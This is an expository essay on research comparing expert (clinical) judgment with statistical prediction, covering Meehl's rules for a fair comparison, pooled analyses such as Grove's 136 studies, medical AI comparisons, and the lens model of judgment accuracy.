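# Task conditions under which statistical prediction beats expert judgment

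## Clinical judgment, statistical prediction and a fair comparison between them

Clinical judgment and statistical prediction are two ways of turning information about a case into a forecast. In clinical judgment, a person weighs the information in their head. The word "clinical" comes from psychology and psychiatry, but the person may also be a loan officer, a parole board member or a dean of admissions. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule based on the recorded outcomes of earlier cases combines the information. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, and in large numbers of studies since the 1950s, and the rule has usually matched or beaten the person. Few people who know the studies now dispute this result. It is less clear which features of the tasks produced it, and therefore how far it applies to other kinds of work.

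### One forecast made two ways

Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study shows what such a comparison involves. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, reproduces a summary of the study by Paul Meehl, the psychologist who later made the dispute famous. Sarbin followed 162 freshmen, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. The task was to forecast each student's honor-point ratio, a grade average, at the end of the first quarter. The outcome against which a researcher scores the clinical and statistical forecasts is called the criterion, and a piece of information that may help to predict it is called a cue.

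One forecast came from a clerk. The clerk took two cues, the student's percentile rank in high school and score on a college aptitude test, and put them into a regression equation, a formula of the form

predicted grade = *a* + *b*₁ × (high-school rank) + *b*₂ × (test score).

The numbers *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ came from an earlier group of students whose grades were already on file, and the clerk used no judgment.

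The other forecast came from one of five counsellors in the university's counselling bureau, four of them with doctorates, who placed the student on an eight-point scale. The counsellor had the clerk's two numbers, a preliminary interviewer's notes, the results of a vocational interest test, a personality inventory and further aptitude and achievement tests, and an eight-page form on which the student had described things such as hobbies, siblings and whether there was a quiet place to study at home. The counsellor also interviewed the student before classes began.

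Sarbin compared the forecasts with the grades using a correlation, which is 0 when forecasts and outcomes have no linear relation and 1 when they line up perfectly. For the men, the counsellors' forecasts correlated .35 with actual grades and the equation's .45. For the women, the figures were .69 and .70. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the forecasts account for, so among the men the equation accounted for about 20 per cent and the counsellors for about 12. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call that eight-point gap significant, whereas Meehl in 1954 had reported no significant difference between the methods. With only 73 men, the gap is weak evidence either way. It is safer to conclude that an interview and a thick file gave the counsellors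 no visible advantage over a clerk putting two numbers into an equation.

For a criterion with only two values, such as whether a parolee reoffends, researchers often report the hit rate instead, which is the percentage of correct forecasts.

### Combining information and collecting it

In Grove and Meehl's view, reading Sarbin's study as showing that tests beat interviews confuses the kind of data with the way of combining them. A psychologist who looks over a page of test scores and forms an impression is making a clinical judgment from test data. An equation can also include an impression from an interview, if somebody records it in a form the equation can use. For example, Sarbin's counsellors could have rated each student's determination from one to five, and the clerk could have added the rating to the formula as a third cue.

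In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. None of its 30 items was a test score. Some were matters of record, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were highly interpretive, such as a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral" in Freud's sense. The scale predicted better than the psychiatric staff, even though it relied heavily on their impressions.

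Another study in Meehl's review separates the two skills more clearly. Experienced readers rated several fairly complex factors from records of clients' initial interviews. A crude index made from those ratings correlated .52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. The same readers also made overall yes-or-no forecasts from the same interviews, but these forecasts had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. They could evidently see things in the interviews that mattered but could not combine them into a valid forecast.

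Gathering inputs and combining them are not always easy to tell apart. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, ask whether an expert's sense of the whole case, a "gestalt characteristic", is one more input or already a combination of inputs. They leave the question open because someone has perceived and coded nearly every input before it enters a formula. The question matters because a formula that uses an expert's rating of the whole case includes some clinical judgment.

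### What makes a method actuarial

Writers on the subject use "mechanical", "actuarial" and "statistical" almost interchangeably, though the differences sometimes matter. "Mechanical" is the broadest term. Grove and Meehl apply it to any procedure that gives exactly reproducible predictions, even a single cue with an arbitrary cut-off. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses "mechanical rule" to mean an algorithm, and one example is an income threshold for a tax credit, which involves no record of past outcomes.

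In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl call a method actuarial only if it is automatic and rests on empirically established relations between the data and the outcome. Automatic means that nobody uses discretion in getting from the data to the conclusion, so a counsellor who adjusts an equation's forecast is using clinical judgment. In Melton's study of 543 freshmen, counsellors who did this tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. The requirement of empirically established relations excludes an automatic program that only reproduces an expert's rules of thumb, because nobody has checked those rules against outcomes.

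By this standard, some of the best-known early "actuarial" methods qualify only loosely. Wittman set the scale's weights by judgment, based on the importance given to each item in earlier studies. In his 1928 study of parole in Illinois, the earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable, using expert opinion to decide which way each factor counted. Neither method made the best use of outcome data, so their success is evidence for combining information consistently more than for using sophisticated statistics.

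### Meehl's rules for a fair contest

Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) grew out of lectures he gave in 1947. Grove (2005) credits Meehl with moving the question to the centre of applied psychology. The book reviewed between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly one admits them, and in all but one the actuarial forecasts were about equal to the clinician's or better. Grove and Meehl later pooled 136 studies and found a similar pattern. Meehl thought the studies he reviewed in the book had defects, and he asked for further work to establish the kinds of situation in which each method does better.

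He also set ground rules for the comparison. Dawes and colleagues single out two as the most important: both methods should use exactly the same data, and the formula should not benefit from chance features of the cases used to build it. Judging both methods by the same criterion is just as necessary, though writers tend to take it for granted.

Researchers have often broken the same-data rule, nearly always in the expert's favour. Sarbin, for example, gave the counsellors an interview and a file that the clerk never used. Dawes and colleagues found no study in which the clinician had only part of what went into the formula. The expert's extra information cannot explain a win or draw for the formula, but it might explain a win for the expert. Dawes and colleagues discuss a hospital study in which a critical care doctor predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severely ill patients.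 The doctor had also examined the patient, taken a history and reviewed the X-rays, so may have combined the facts better or just had more of them. A later version of the system, APACHE-III, outperformed such judgments in predicting whether intensive-care patients would survive to leave hospital.

A common criterion requires both sides to forecast the same cases, which Burgess's parole study did not ensure. In Meehl's account, when two prison psychiatrists predicted that a parolee would succeed, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the tally of factors. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69. The psychiatrists look slightly better on the successes, but they could classify a man as "doubtful", which the tally could not, so they may have avoided the hardest cases. (Recht gives 86 and 51 per cent for the tally,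 with the cut-off at ten favourable factors. Hit rates change with the cut-off, which may explain the discrepancy.) The criterion should also be independent of the people making the forecasts. In Wittman's study a staff meeting judged how well each patient had recovered, and Grove and Meehl suspect that this made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were.

Recht thinks that once everyone agrees to use an average score as the common criterion, the game is "rigged" in favour of counting. Suppose each forecast is scored with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Among cases that look identical on the available cues, let *q* be the fraction in which the event happens. The average score for that group is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p*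 = *q*. The best possible forecast is therefore the group's outcome rate, which is a statistic.

The algebra is right, but it proves less than the word "rigged" implies. It identifies the ideal forecast for a given set of cues, but it does not show that a formula fitted to a few hundred old cases will come closer to that ideal than an experienced counsellor will. It also does not cover a counsellor who has further cues. These are empirical questions, which is why the studies are needed.

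### Testing on new cases

The rule against profiting from chance is needed because regression picks the weights that best fit the cases in hand, flukes included, which makes the equation look better on those cases than it is. Even if its cues are worthless, an equation with *k* cues fitted to *n* cases will appear, on average, to account for a share *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation. That share is about 1 per cent with two cues and 162 students, which hardly matters, but 34 per cent with 20 cues and 60 cases.

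Dawes and colleagues describe a standard correction, the Wherry-Lord formula, which subtracts this chance share from the apparent share and divides the result by one minus the chance share. If an equation with 20 cues and 60 cases appears to account for half the variation, the corrected share is about 24 per cent.

The more direct remedy is cross-validation, which means testing the formula on cases not used to build it. Sarbin's equation met this standard because its weights came from an earlier group of students. The index made from the interview readers' ratings shows the usual shrinkage, with its correlation falling from .62 on the cases used to build it to .52 on the new ones. Dawes and colleagues remark that "validation" might be the better name. Machine-learning practitioners now often use "cross-validation" to mean splitting one data set several times and holding out a different part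 each time, but the principle is the same.

A researcher can also avoid the problem by giving every cue equal weight, which leaves no weights to overfit, or by using a very large sample. Burgess did both, with 21 equally weighted factors and some 3,000 parolees. Meehl acknowledged that some of the early studies in his review had tested equations on the same cases used to set the weights, which favours the formula. But he also pointed out that only seven of the studies with several cues had used efficient empirical weights, while eight had relied on judgment or other poor methods, which puts the formula at a disadvantage.

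Experts, too, should be singled out before the results are known. In 1936 Henry Chauncey compared a two-cue equation with three members of the freshman dean's office at Harvard, who forecast the grades of 100 students. All four sets of forecasts correlated with the actual grades in the .60s, and the equation came second. Nobody had picked out the top forecaster beforehand, and with 100 students that person's lead over the equation was not significant. Meehl worried that the "good" clinician in such a study may only be the luckiest of several people of about equal skill, and that one would need a further round of forecasts to find out.

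### Four conditions, and work that may lack them

Sarbin's task had four features that favored statistical prediction. The relation between cues and outcome was stable, since high-school rank and test scores predicted grades in 1939 much as they had for the students whose data supplied the weights. There were many similar cases, because a new class of freshmen arrived every autumn. The university kept a record of every student's grades. The criterion was also fixed, since the honor-point ratio was the agreed measure of success for both the clerk and the counsellor.

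Recht similarly describes Meehl's argument as applying when there is a short list of possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the future resembles the past. On Recht's reading, Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

Much of the work that people now give AI systems is open-ended in a related sense. Open-ended delegation means giving an AI system a goal without fully specifying beforehand the steps, the relevant information or the standard of success. For example, a magazine publisher might ask an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions on its own, to find out why subscribers are leaving and do something about it. The agent has to decide whether to read complaints, compare rivals' prices or examine the cancellation page, and the publisher may not know what would count as a good remedy until they see one. If the publisher asked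 only for the probability that a particular subscriber will cancel within 90 days, that would be a prediction task much like the one Sarbin gave the clerk.

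## Which tasks the comparisons covered and what they found

The claim that formulas usually match or beat experts rests on pooled analyses, because no single comparison the size of Sarbin's, which covered 162 freshmen, could settle a general question. In a pooled analysis, researchers gather all the comparisons they can find, convert the results to one scale and look at the overall pattern. The pattern is consistent, though less dramatic than its reputation suggests, and in many of the exceptions the expert had information that the formula lacked.

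### The 136 studies

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) contains the full analysis of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had summarised four years earlier. The studies came from psychology and medicine, and each had to report how accurately at least one person and at least one mechanical procedure predicted the same outcome. Some reported hit rates and others correlations, so Grove and colleagues converted the results to a common scale and compared the clinicians' accuracy with that of the mechanical procedures.

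Grove and colleagues counted a study as a tie unless one side led by the equivalent of nine or ten percentage points in hit rate. (Recht gives the cut-off as about five points.) By this standard, the formula won 63 studies, the clinicians won eight, and the other 65 were ties. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis. Recht points out that formulas also won by a wide margin more often than clinicians did.

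Ties slightly outnumbered wins for the formula, and clinicians were rarely much better, so the common summary "formulas beat experts" is inexact. A tie still matters in practice, because having a clerk work through an equation costs far less than having a counsellor interview a student.

Grove and colleagues also found that the clinicians' training, their experience and the amount of data they had made no significant difference to the gap between them and the formulas. The formulas' lead was larger when the data included a clinical interview, which most clinicians would not expect. The studies differed in many other ways, so a moderate benefit of experience could easily have gone undetected. But the results make it unlikely that the formulas did better mainly because the clinicians were beginners.

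### Psychosis, brain damage and bankruptcy

Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study is one of the cleanest comparisons. The task was to decide whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire scored on several separate scales. Goldberg looked for a formula to reproduce the diagnoses patients had received when they left hospital. The best one was to add the scores on three scales, subtract the scores on two others, and call the patient psychotic if the result was 45 or more.

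Goldberg then tested the rule and 29 judges on 861 new profiles from seven hospitals and clinics. Some judges had hardly used the MMPI before, and others were psychologists with long experience of it. The rule was right in 70 per cent of cases and the judges in 62 per cent on average. The best judge reached 67 per cent, according to the 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl. In three of the seven settings, the rule did only about as well as the average judge.

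The judges and the rule used the same numbers, and the rule came from data on other patients, so the study meets Meehl's two main requirements. Its criterion is weaker because a discharge diagnosis is itself a clinician's opinion, so the 70 per cent measures agreement with hospital staff rather than with an independent fact about the patient. The judges also saw only the profile, whereas a psychologist on a ward would have met the patient, though Grove's result for interviews makes it doubtful that a meeting would have helped much.

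Leli and Filskov (1984) found a much larger gap. Their clinicians tried to identify progressive brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A rule built on one set of cases classified 83 per cent of a new set correctly. From the same test results, inexperienced clinicians classified 63 per cent correctly and experienced ones 58 per cent. In another condition, where clinicians also saw the rule's conclusions, the inexperienced group classified 68 per cent correctly and the experienced group 75 per cent. Both groups would have done better by copying the rule. The experienced clinicians' lower score without the rule may well be due to chance, but it is consistent with Grove's failure to find any benefit from experience.

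Robert Libby's 1976 study is closer to ordinary commercial work. As Dawes and colleagues describe it, loan officers from small and large banks received financial information on 60 firms and had to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for a statistical method. The 82 per cent comes from models that two other researchers, Beaver and Deacon, had published in 1966 and 1972, so the two figures are not quite from a single test. The gap is about five firms out of 60. It is unclear how well the result carries over to a bank, where far fewer than half of the borrowers fail and a loan officer can telephone a firm with questions.

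Goldberg and Libby each found a gap of eight percentage points. Judged by hit rate alone, both results would be ties under Grove's cut-off, though writers regularly cite them as victories for the formula. One side may therefore have had a modest advantage in some of the 65 ties.

A formula can also beat expert judgment while predicting badly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where an interviewer rated each prisoner's prospects and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed in some way. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated more than .06 with any of the outcomes. A formula based on the type of offence, the number of past convictions and the number of recent violations of prison rules reached a correlation of .22. That accounts for only about 5 per cent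 of the variation, so anyone who relied on the formula would still have been wrong about many parolees.

### Counselling, hiring and medical scans

In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a pooled analysis of 67 studies, spanning 56 years, of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the sample that met their strictest standards, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate than clinical ones. Recht reports that the statistical method did better in 52 per cent of 48 comparisons, the two performed similarly in 38 per cent, and the clinician did better in 10 per cent. This is close to Grove's result, with slightly more wins for the clinician.

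The two analyses differ on what affects the gap. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that it varied with the kind of outcome, the setting in which practitioners gathered the data, the type of formula and the amount of information available to each side. Grove and colleagues had found no significant effect of the amount of data. The two groups covered different studies and may not have measured "amount" in the same way, so neither finding is settled.

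Employers and universities make similar predictions when they choose among applicants. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies under stricter rules than usual. The expert and the formula had to predict the same criterion. With one partial exception, the expert had all the information the formula used, and could have more. Kuncel and colleagues also left out results for formulas whose cues the original researchers had picked after seeing which ones worked, because this would have unfairly favored the formula.

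The table shows the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation and the expert for about 8. The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations in question, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the gap. However, some of the formula's lead depends on the method used to correct for overfitting. Under the strictest correction, the lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not predict better than the formula on either.

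The near tie in the last row, which covers outcomes such as faculty evaluations and degree completion, depends heavily on one small sample. In a 1964 study by Robertson and Hall, faculty ratings of 38 students correlated .74 with the students' later achievement, while the formula's predictions correlated .54. This is the only one of the 25 samples in which the experts did better, and the faculty had a measure of the students' achievement that the formula did not use. Without this sample, the experts' average in the last row falls to about .38, and the formula's average hardly changes.

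Several of the pooled analyses from 2025 and 2026 compare doctors with deep-learning systems, which learn to classify scans from many labelled examples. Researchers usually score both on sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom a method flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the method clears.

*Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (2026) covers eight studies in which AI systems and clinicians assessed the same patients. The systems had a sensitivity and a specificity of 88 per cent, compared with 77 and 80 per cent for the clinicians. The studies varied a good deal and lacked formal paired tests of the difference. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* (2026) concerns tears in the wall of the body's main artery. In four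 studies with 13 clinicians, the systems detected 93 per cent of the tears and the clinicians 79 per cent. The clinicians correctly ruled out a tear in 92 per cent of patients without one and the systems in 89 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

*AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection* (2025) reports no significant difference between AI systems and radiologists in detecting torn knee ligaments. Results varied greatly between studies, and chance explains almost none of that variation.

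These results broadly resemble Grove's: the machine did better in some comparisons, about as well in others, and clearly worse in few. But they reflect how well information is gathered as well as how well it is combined. In Wittman's study of electroshock therapy, people made the observations and the scale only added them up. A deep-learning system works directly from the scan, so when it outperforms a radiologist, it may have detected more, weighed the same signs better, or both.

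### When the expert knew more

Clinicians beat the formula in eight of the studies in Grove's analysis, and in seven of those they had more data than the formula. They also had more data in many contests that they lost or drew, including Sarbin's. Extra information therefore seems nearly necessary for an expert to win, but far from sufficient. Presumably the extra facts also have to bear strongly on the outcome, and the expert has to give them roughly the right weight.

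The most persistent exceptions come from intensive care. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) pooled 12 studies and concluded that doctors predicted death more accurately than scoring systems did in the first 24 hours after admission. In the seven studies that allowed a comparison of the area under the curve, the doctors scored .85 and the scoring systems .63. This measure is the probability that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score .5. The results make it harder to accept that better formulas eventually match experts, as the success of APACHE-III after the defeat of APACHE-II might suggest.

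This large difference is contrary to the general pattern. Some of it probably comes from things doctors notice at the bedside that a score leaves out, but some may be an artefact. Intensive-care doctors help to decide whether to continue life support, and a doctor who expects a patient to die may recommend stopping treatment, which makes the forecast come true. A score that nobody consults cannot influence the outcome. The 12 studies were observational, so it is hard to know how much of the difference this explains.

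More recent studies are less favourable to the doctors. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (2023) reports that staff estimates and prognostic models performed about equally well, but that staff overestimated the risk of death. This only partly conflicts with the earlier result, because the area under the curve depends only on how a method ranks the patients. Doctors who overestimated every patient's risk by 20 percentage points would keep the same ranking and score, but they would give families badly misleading figures.

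In emergency medicine, *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* (2023) reports that a score called mSOFA predicted mortality better than the doctors did. The score included laboratory results that the doctors had not seen when they made their forecasts, while the doctors knew the patients' medical histories, which the score left out. Dawes and colleagues call this relation between the two sets of information "disjunctive" and consider such comparisons particularly difficult to interpret. Either side could do better because it had better information or because it used its information better.

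Diagnosis is another area where formulas have a less impressive record. Sanders and colleagues (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, looked at rules that use statistics on earlier cases to estimate whether a patient has a disease. They found only limited research, and the rules were rarely better than doctors. Usually one method missed fewer cases of disease and the other correctly cleared more healthy patients. They think the doctors and the rules probably used different thresholds for classifying a patient as ill.

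Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a blood clot in the lung. A cautious rule flags 48 of the 50, along with 475 patients who have no clot. A doctor flags 43, along with 285 who have no clot. The doctor has the higher hit rate, with 708 patients classified correctly to the rule's 523, but misses seven clots while the rule misses two. Which of them did better depends on how bad it is to miss a clot compared with sending a healthy person for a scan, and accuracy statistics don't measure that. The same problem affects any pooled analysis that uses hit rates, including Grove's, because a difference in hit rate may reflect each side's threshold for flagging a case as well as its ability to tell cases apart.

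The clearest evidence for the value of extra information comes from business forecasting. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers with simple statistical models in five forecasting situations. A combination of the two always beat either one alone. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation than the better of the two, a relative improvement of 16 per cent. Blattberg and Hoch considered a simple combination that gave the model and the manager equal weight.

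They called the managers' contribution intuition, but explained, in a passage that Dawes and colleagues quote, that the managers "clearly had more information available to them than did the models". This helps to reconcile their result with the older research. Dawes and colleagues report that when experts and formulas work from the same coded cues, the part of an expert's judgment that a simple equation cannot reproduce is unrelated to accuracy. The managers' judgments did add something useful to the model, most likely because the managers knew things that nobody had put into it. The half-and-half recipe is also a kind of formula, because it fixes the weight of the manager's opinion in advance and the manager cannot raise it in a particular month.

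In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, and it predicted stock returns better than most professional analysts. The measure of success was how close each forecast came to the actual share price at the end of the year. The analysts did better when institutional knowledge was crucial, such as for firms with many intangible assets or in financial distress. According to IR Magazine's account of the research, *From man versus machine to man plus machine*, analysts also do relatively well with smaller companies and with shares that are hard to trade.

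Cao and colleagues found that the AI did best when information was transparent but there was a lot of it, which suggests that the analysts' advantage lay in knowing things about a company that its published documents do not reveal. They may also have had an advantage because distressed firms are fairly rare and tend to get into trouble in different ways, which gives a statistical system fewer comparable cases to learn from. The results fit either explanation, or both. Combining the analysts' forecasts with the AI's substantially reduced extreme errors, so the analysts added something even though the AI beat most of them.

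In these exceptions, a formula given the experts' extra facts might have won, and Dawes and colleagues suggest that what doctors pick up at the bedside could go into a scoring system. This is a fair point about how to combine information, but it is less helpful to a hospital or bank choosing between the expert and the formula it actually has. Before a fact can go into a formula, somebody must notice that it matters, find a way to record it, and collect enough cases to estimate its weight. Until then, the expert may be the only one who can use it.

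### What the entry rules left out

Dawes and colleagues list ten areas in which studies have shown that statistical prediction did better than expert judgment, including academic success, bankruptcy, survival after a cancer diagnosis, military training, heart attacks, parole violations and the dismissal of police officers. Meehl wrote in 1986 that the comparisons ranged from football results to liver disease.

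The tasks vary much less in form. In all of those areas, they involve a set of separate cases, a short list of possible outcomes or a single scale, and a record of what happened to each case. The person and the formula both have to answer in those terms. The tasks share these features because a study without them could not have entered the pooled analyses. Kuncel and colleagues, for instance, required a correlation between each method's forecasts and exactly the same criterion. Nobody can calculate such a correlation for a task that has no agreed criterion or comes up only once.

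The requirement is reasonable, since accuracy can't be measured without it, but it means that the pooled results describe only the tasks that met it. For example, a student who came to the counselling bureau at Minnesota might want to know what to study, or might have a problem that neither student nor counsellor could yet name. Sarbin tested only the part of the counsellors' work that he could score. He could not have compared them with the clerk's equation on the rest, because the equation could not address those problems and there was no record of right answers. Recht makes a similar point about the whole literature, that people can compare humans with machines only on problems they have already put in a form a machine can handle.

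A second, milder kind of selection affects the tasks that do have a criterion. A comparison requires a formula, and researchers are probably more likely to build one where good records exist and a few cues look promising, which would tilt the published studies towards tasks that suit formulas. The size of this effect is hard to measure. It would have to be very large to reverse the formulas' 63-to-eight lead over clinicians, but it could mean that the typical advantage on scorable tasks is somewhat smaller than the published average.

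Dawes, Faust and Meehl answered the general worry about selection in their 1989 article. They accepted that nobody can say exactly how representative the studies are, because nobody has a complete list of the judgments that experts make about people. But nearly all of the about 100 studies they had, on very different subjects, came out the same way. If one treats the studies as repeated samples from the whole range of diagnoses and predictions about human behaviour, drawing so many exceptions would be a strange coincidence. They concluded that the advantage of statistical prediction is general and probably extends to many tasks that no one has yet studied. In their view, one should bet that a formula for predicting success at a particular college would do at least as well as the admissions staff.

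The reply is convincing for a question like that one. A new college, a different prison or another disease would present the same sort of task as those in the sample, and an expert who claims to be an exception should show some evidence. The reply is much weaker for tasks that the entry rules excluded. The studies sampled only tasks with a shared criterion and a set of cases to score, so more studies of this kind would not show what happens in tasks with neither. Even someone betting on the college formula assumes that somebody could build it and check it against students' results.

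There are also no contests of this kind to support the belief that an experienced counsellor is better than any program at working out what is troubling a student. The scored studies give some reason for caution about this belief, since experts often thought that interviews and experience gave them an advantage and were usually wrong.

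## Consistency, weights and weak cues

Goldberg's 29 judges worked from the same questionnaire scores as the formula that beat them, so they must have combined the scores less well. A person can do this by giving the cues the wrong weights or by applying reasonable weights inconsistently from one case to the next. Researchers separate these two faults with the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. They also use it to separate both faults from the effect of cues that are only weakly related to the outcome, which limits formulas as much as people.

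### The lens model

In the lens model, a judge cannot see the outcome and must predict it from cues. A counsellor, for example, might predict a student's grades from high-school rank and test score. A researcher fits two regression equations to a set of cases. One predicts the outcomes from the cues. The other, called a model of the judge, predicts the judge's forecasts from the same cues. Its weights show how much each cue usually changes the judge's forecast, and it is fitted without outcome data.

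In 1964 Ledyard Tucker, reworking a result by Hammond, Hursch and Todd, linked the two equations in a single formula for the judge's accuracy:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All five terms are correlations.

- *r*ₐ is accuracy, the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula's predictions. It measures environmental validity, meaning how well the available cues can predict the outcome at all, as far as a weighted sum can capture it.
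- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judge's forecasts and those of the model of the judge.
- *G* is the match between the two linear policies, the correlation between the predictions of the two equations.
- *C* is the match between what the two equations leave out, the correlation between their errors.

If *C* is zero, accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ. None of the three can exceed 1, so a low value for any one limits accuracy however high the others are. The second half of the formula covers anything useful that the judge does beyond adding up the listed cues. For example, the judge may know a fact that is not on the list or see that two cues mean something different together than apart.

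"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for *R*ₛ. A judge who followed a complicated rule exactly would also get a low score, because a weighted sum could not reproduce the forecasts. Researchers use the name because, for many kinds of judgment, a linear equation predicts a judge's forecasts about as well as a second set of forecasts by the same judge on the same cases would.

### Two worked cases

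The table applies the formula to a task with weak cues and a task with strong ones.

| | Weak cues | Strong cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, *R*ₑ | .50 | .95 |
| Match of policies, *G* | .80 | .98 |
| Consistency, *R*ₛ | .70 | .95 |
| Match of what is left out, *C* | .10 | .10 |
| Accuracy of the judge | .34 | .89 |
| Accuracy of the model of the judge | .40 | .93 |
| Accuracy of the best linear formula | .50 | .95 |

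With weak cues, the first half of the formula gives .80 × .50 × .70 = .28. The second half adds .10 × .87 × .71, or about .06, so the judge's accuracy is .34. The model of the judge uses the judge's weights but applies them identically every time, so its *R*ₛ is 1, the second half is zero, and its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ = .40. The best linear formula is equally consistent and also has the right weights, so its accuracy is .50. It accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 12 per cent for the judge.

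With strong cues, the judge reaches .89 against .95 for the best formula. The gap shrinks from .16 to about .06 because the judge is much more consistent and has nearly the right weights. If predictability alone had improved, with *R*ₑ rising to .95 while *G* stayed at .80 and *R*ₛ at .70, the judge would reach .55 and the gap would widen to .40. This is because an erratic judge loses more accuracy when there is more to predict. The gap narrows only if people become more consistent, or weigh the cues better, as the task becomes more predictable.

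There is some evidence that people judge more consistently when outcomes are more predictable, at least in real work. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled the results of lens-model studies and found a correlation of .52 between predictability and consistency across 45 field settings. They found no such link in laboratory experiments, perhaps because participants had little time to adjust to an unfamiliar task.

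Weather forecasting comes close to the second case. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which four forecasters' temperature predictions correlated .96 with the temperatures that followed. Replacing the forecasters with models of themselves would not have improved the predictions. A formula can still do slightly better than experts in such tasks. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein identify two kinds of task where algorithms do better, those that are very predictable and those where cues are weak.

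### Models of judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the 29 judges and 861 MMPI profiles from the 1965 study to test whether a formula built only from a judge's own past decisions could predict better than the judge. Clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, which moves their forecasts up and down for reasons unrelated to the patient. A regression fitted to many forecasts leaves out most of this noise. It also leaves out any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express, so it could predict better or worse than the judge.

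The lens model formula gives the exact condition. The model of the judge wins when

*G* · *R*ₑ · (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

The left side is the accuracy lost through inconsistency, and the right side is the accuracy gained from what the model omits. For the typical clinician in Goldberg's data, *G* was .68, *R*ₑ .46, *R*ₛ .77 and *C* .08. The left side is therefore about .07 and the right side about .05, so the model is slightly more accurate than the clinician.

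In Goldberg's study, 25 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they were modelled on, and the other four were almost level. The task should have favoured the clinicians, because Meehl had originally chosen it on the basis of psychologists' belief that the pattern across the MMPI scales mattered and that adding up separate scores would be a poor substitute for reading the whole profile. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still predicted better than the clinicians in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

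The gains were small, though. The typical clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses and the typical model's .31, while the best linear formula reached .46. Perfect consistency therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between the clinicians and the best formula. Most of the rest came from the clinicians' weights, which reflected mistaken views about which scales mattered. Inconsistency, which writers on this subject often emphasise, reduced their accuracy much less in these data.

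The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a correlation of .35, better than the typical model of a single clinician. A model of this average did slightly worse, at .33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise in the individual ratings and left the model little to remove. However, averaging requires all 29 clinicians to assess every patient, while a model of a clinician can be used without that clinician's time.

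A model of the judge also reproduces the judge's mistakes. Cronbach and Gleser (1965), quoted by Goldberg, pointed out that if several judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. The model will do so in every case, while a less consistent person might sometimes get it right by accident.

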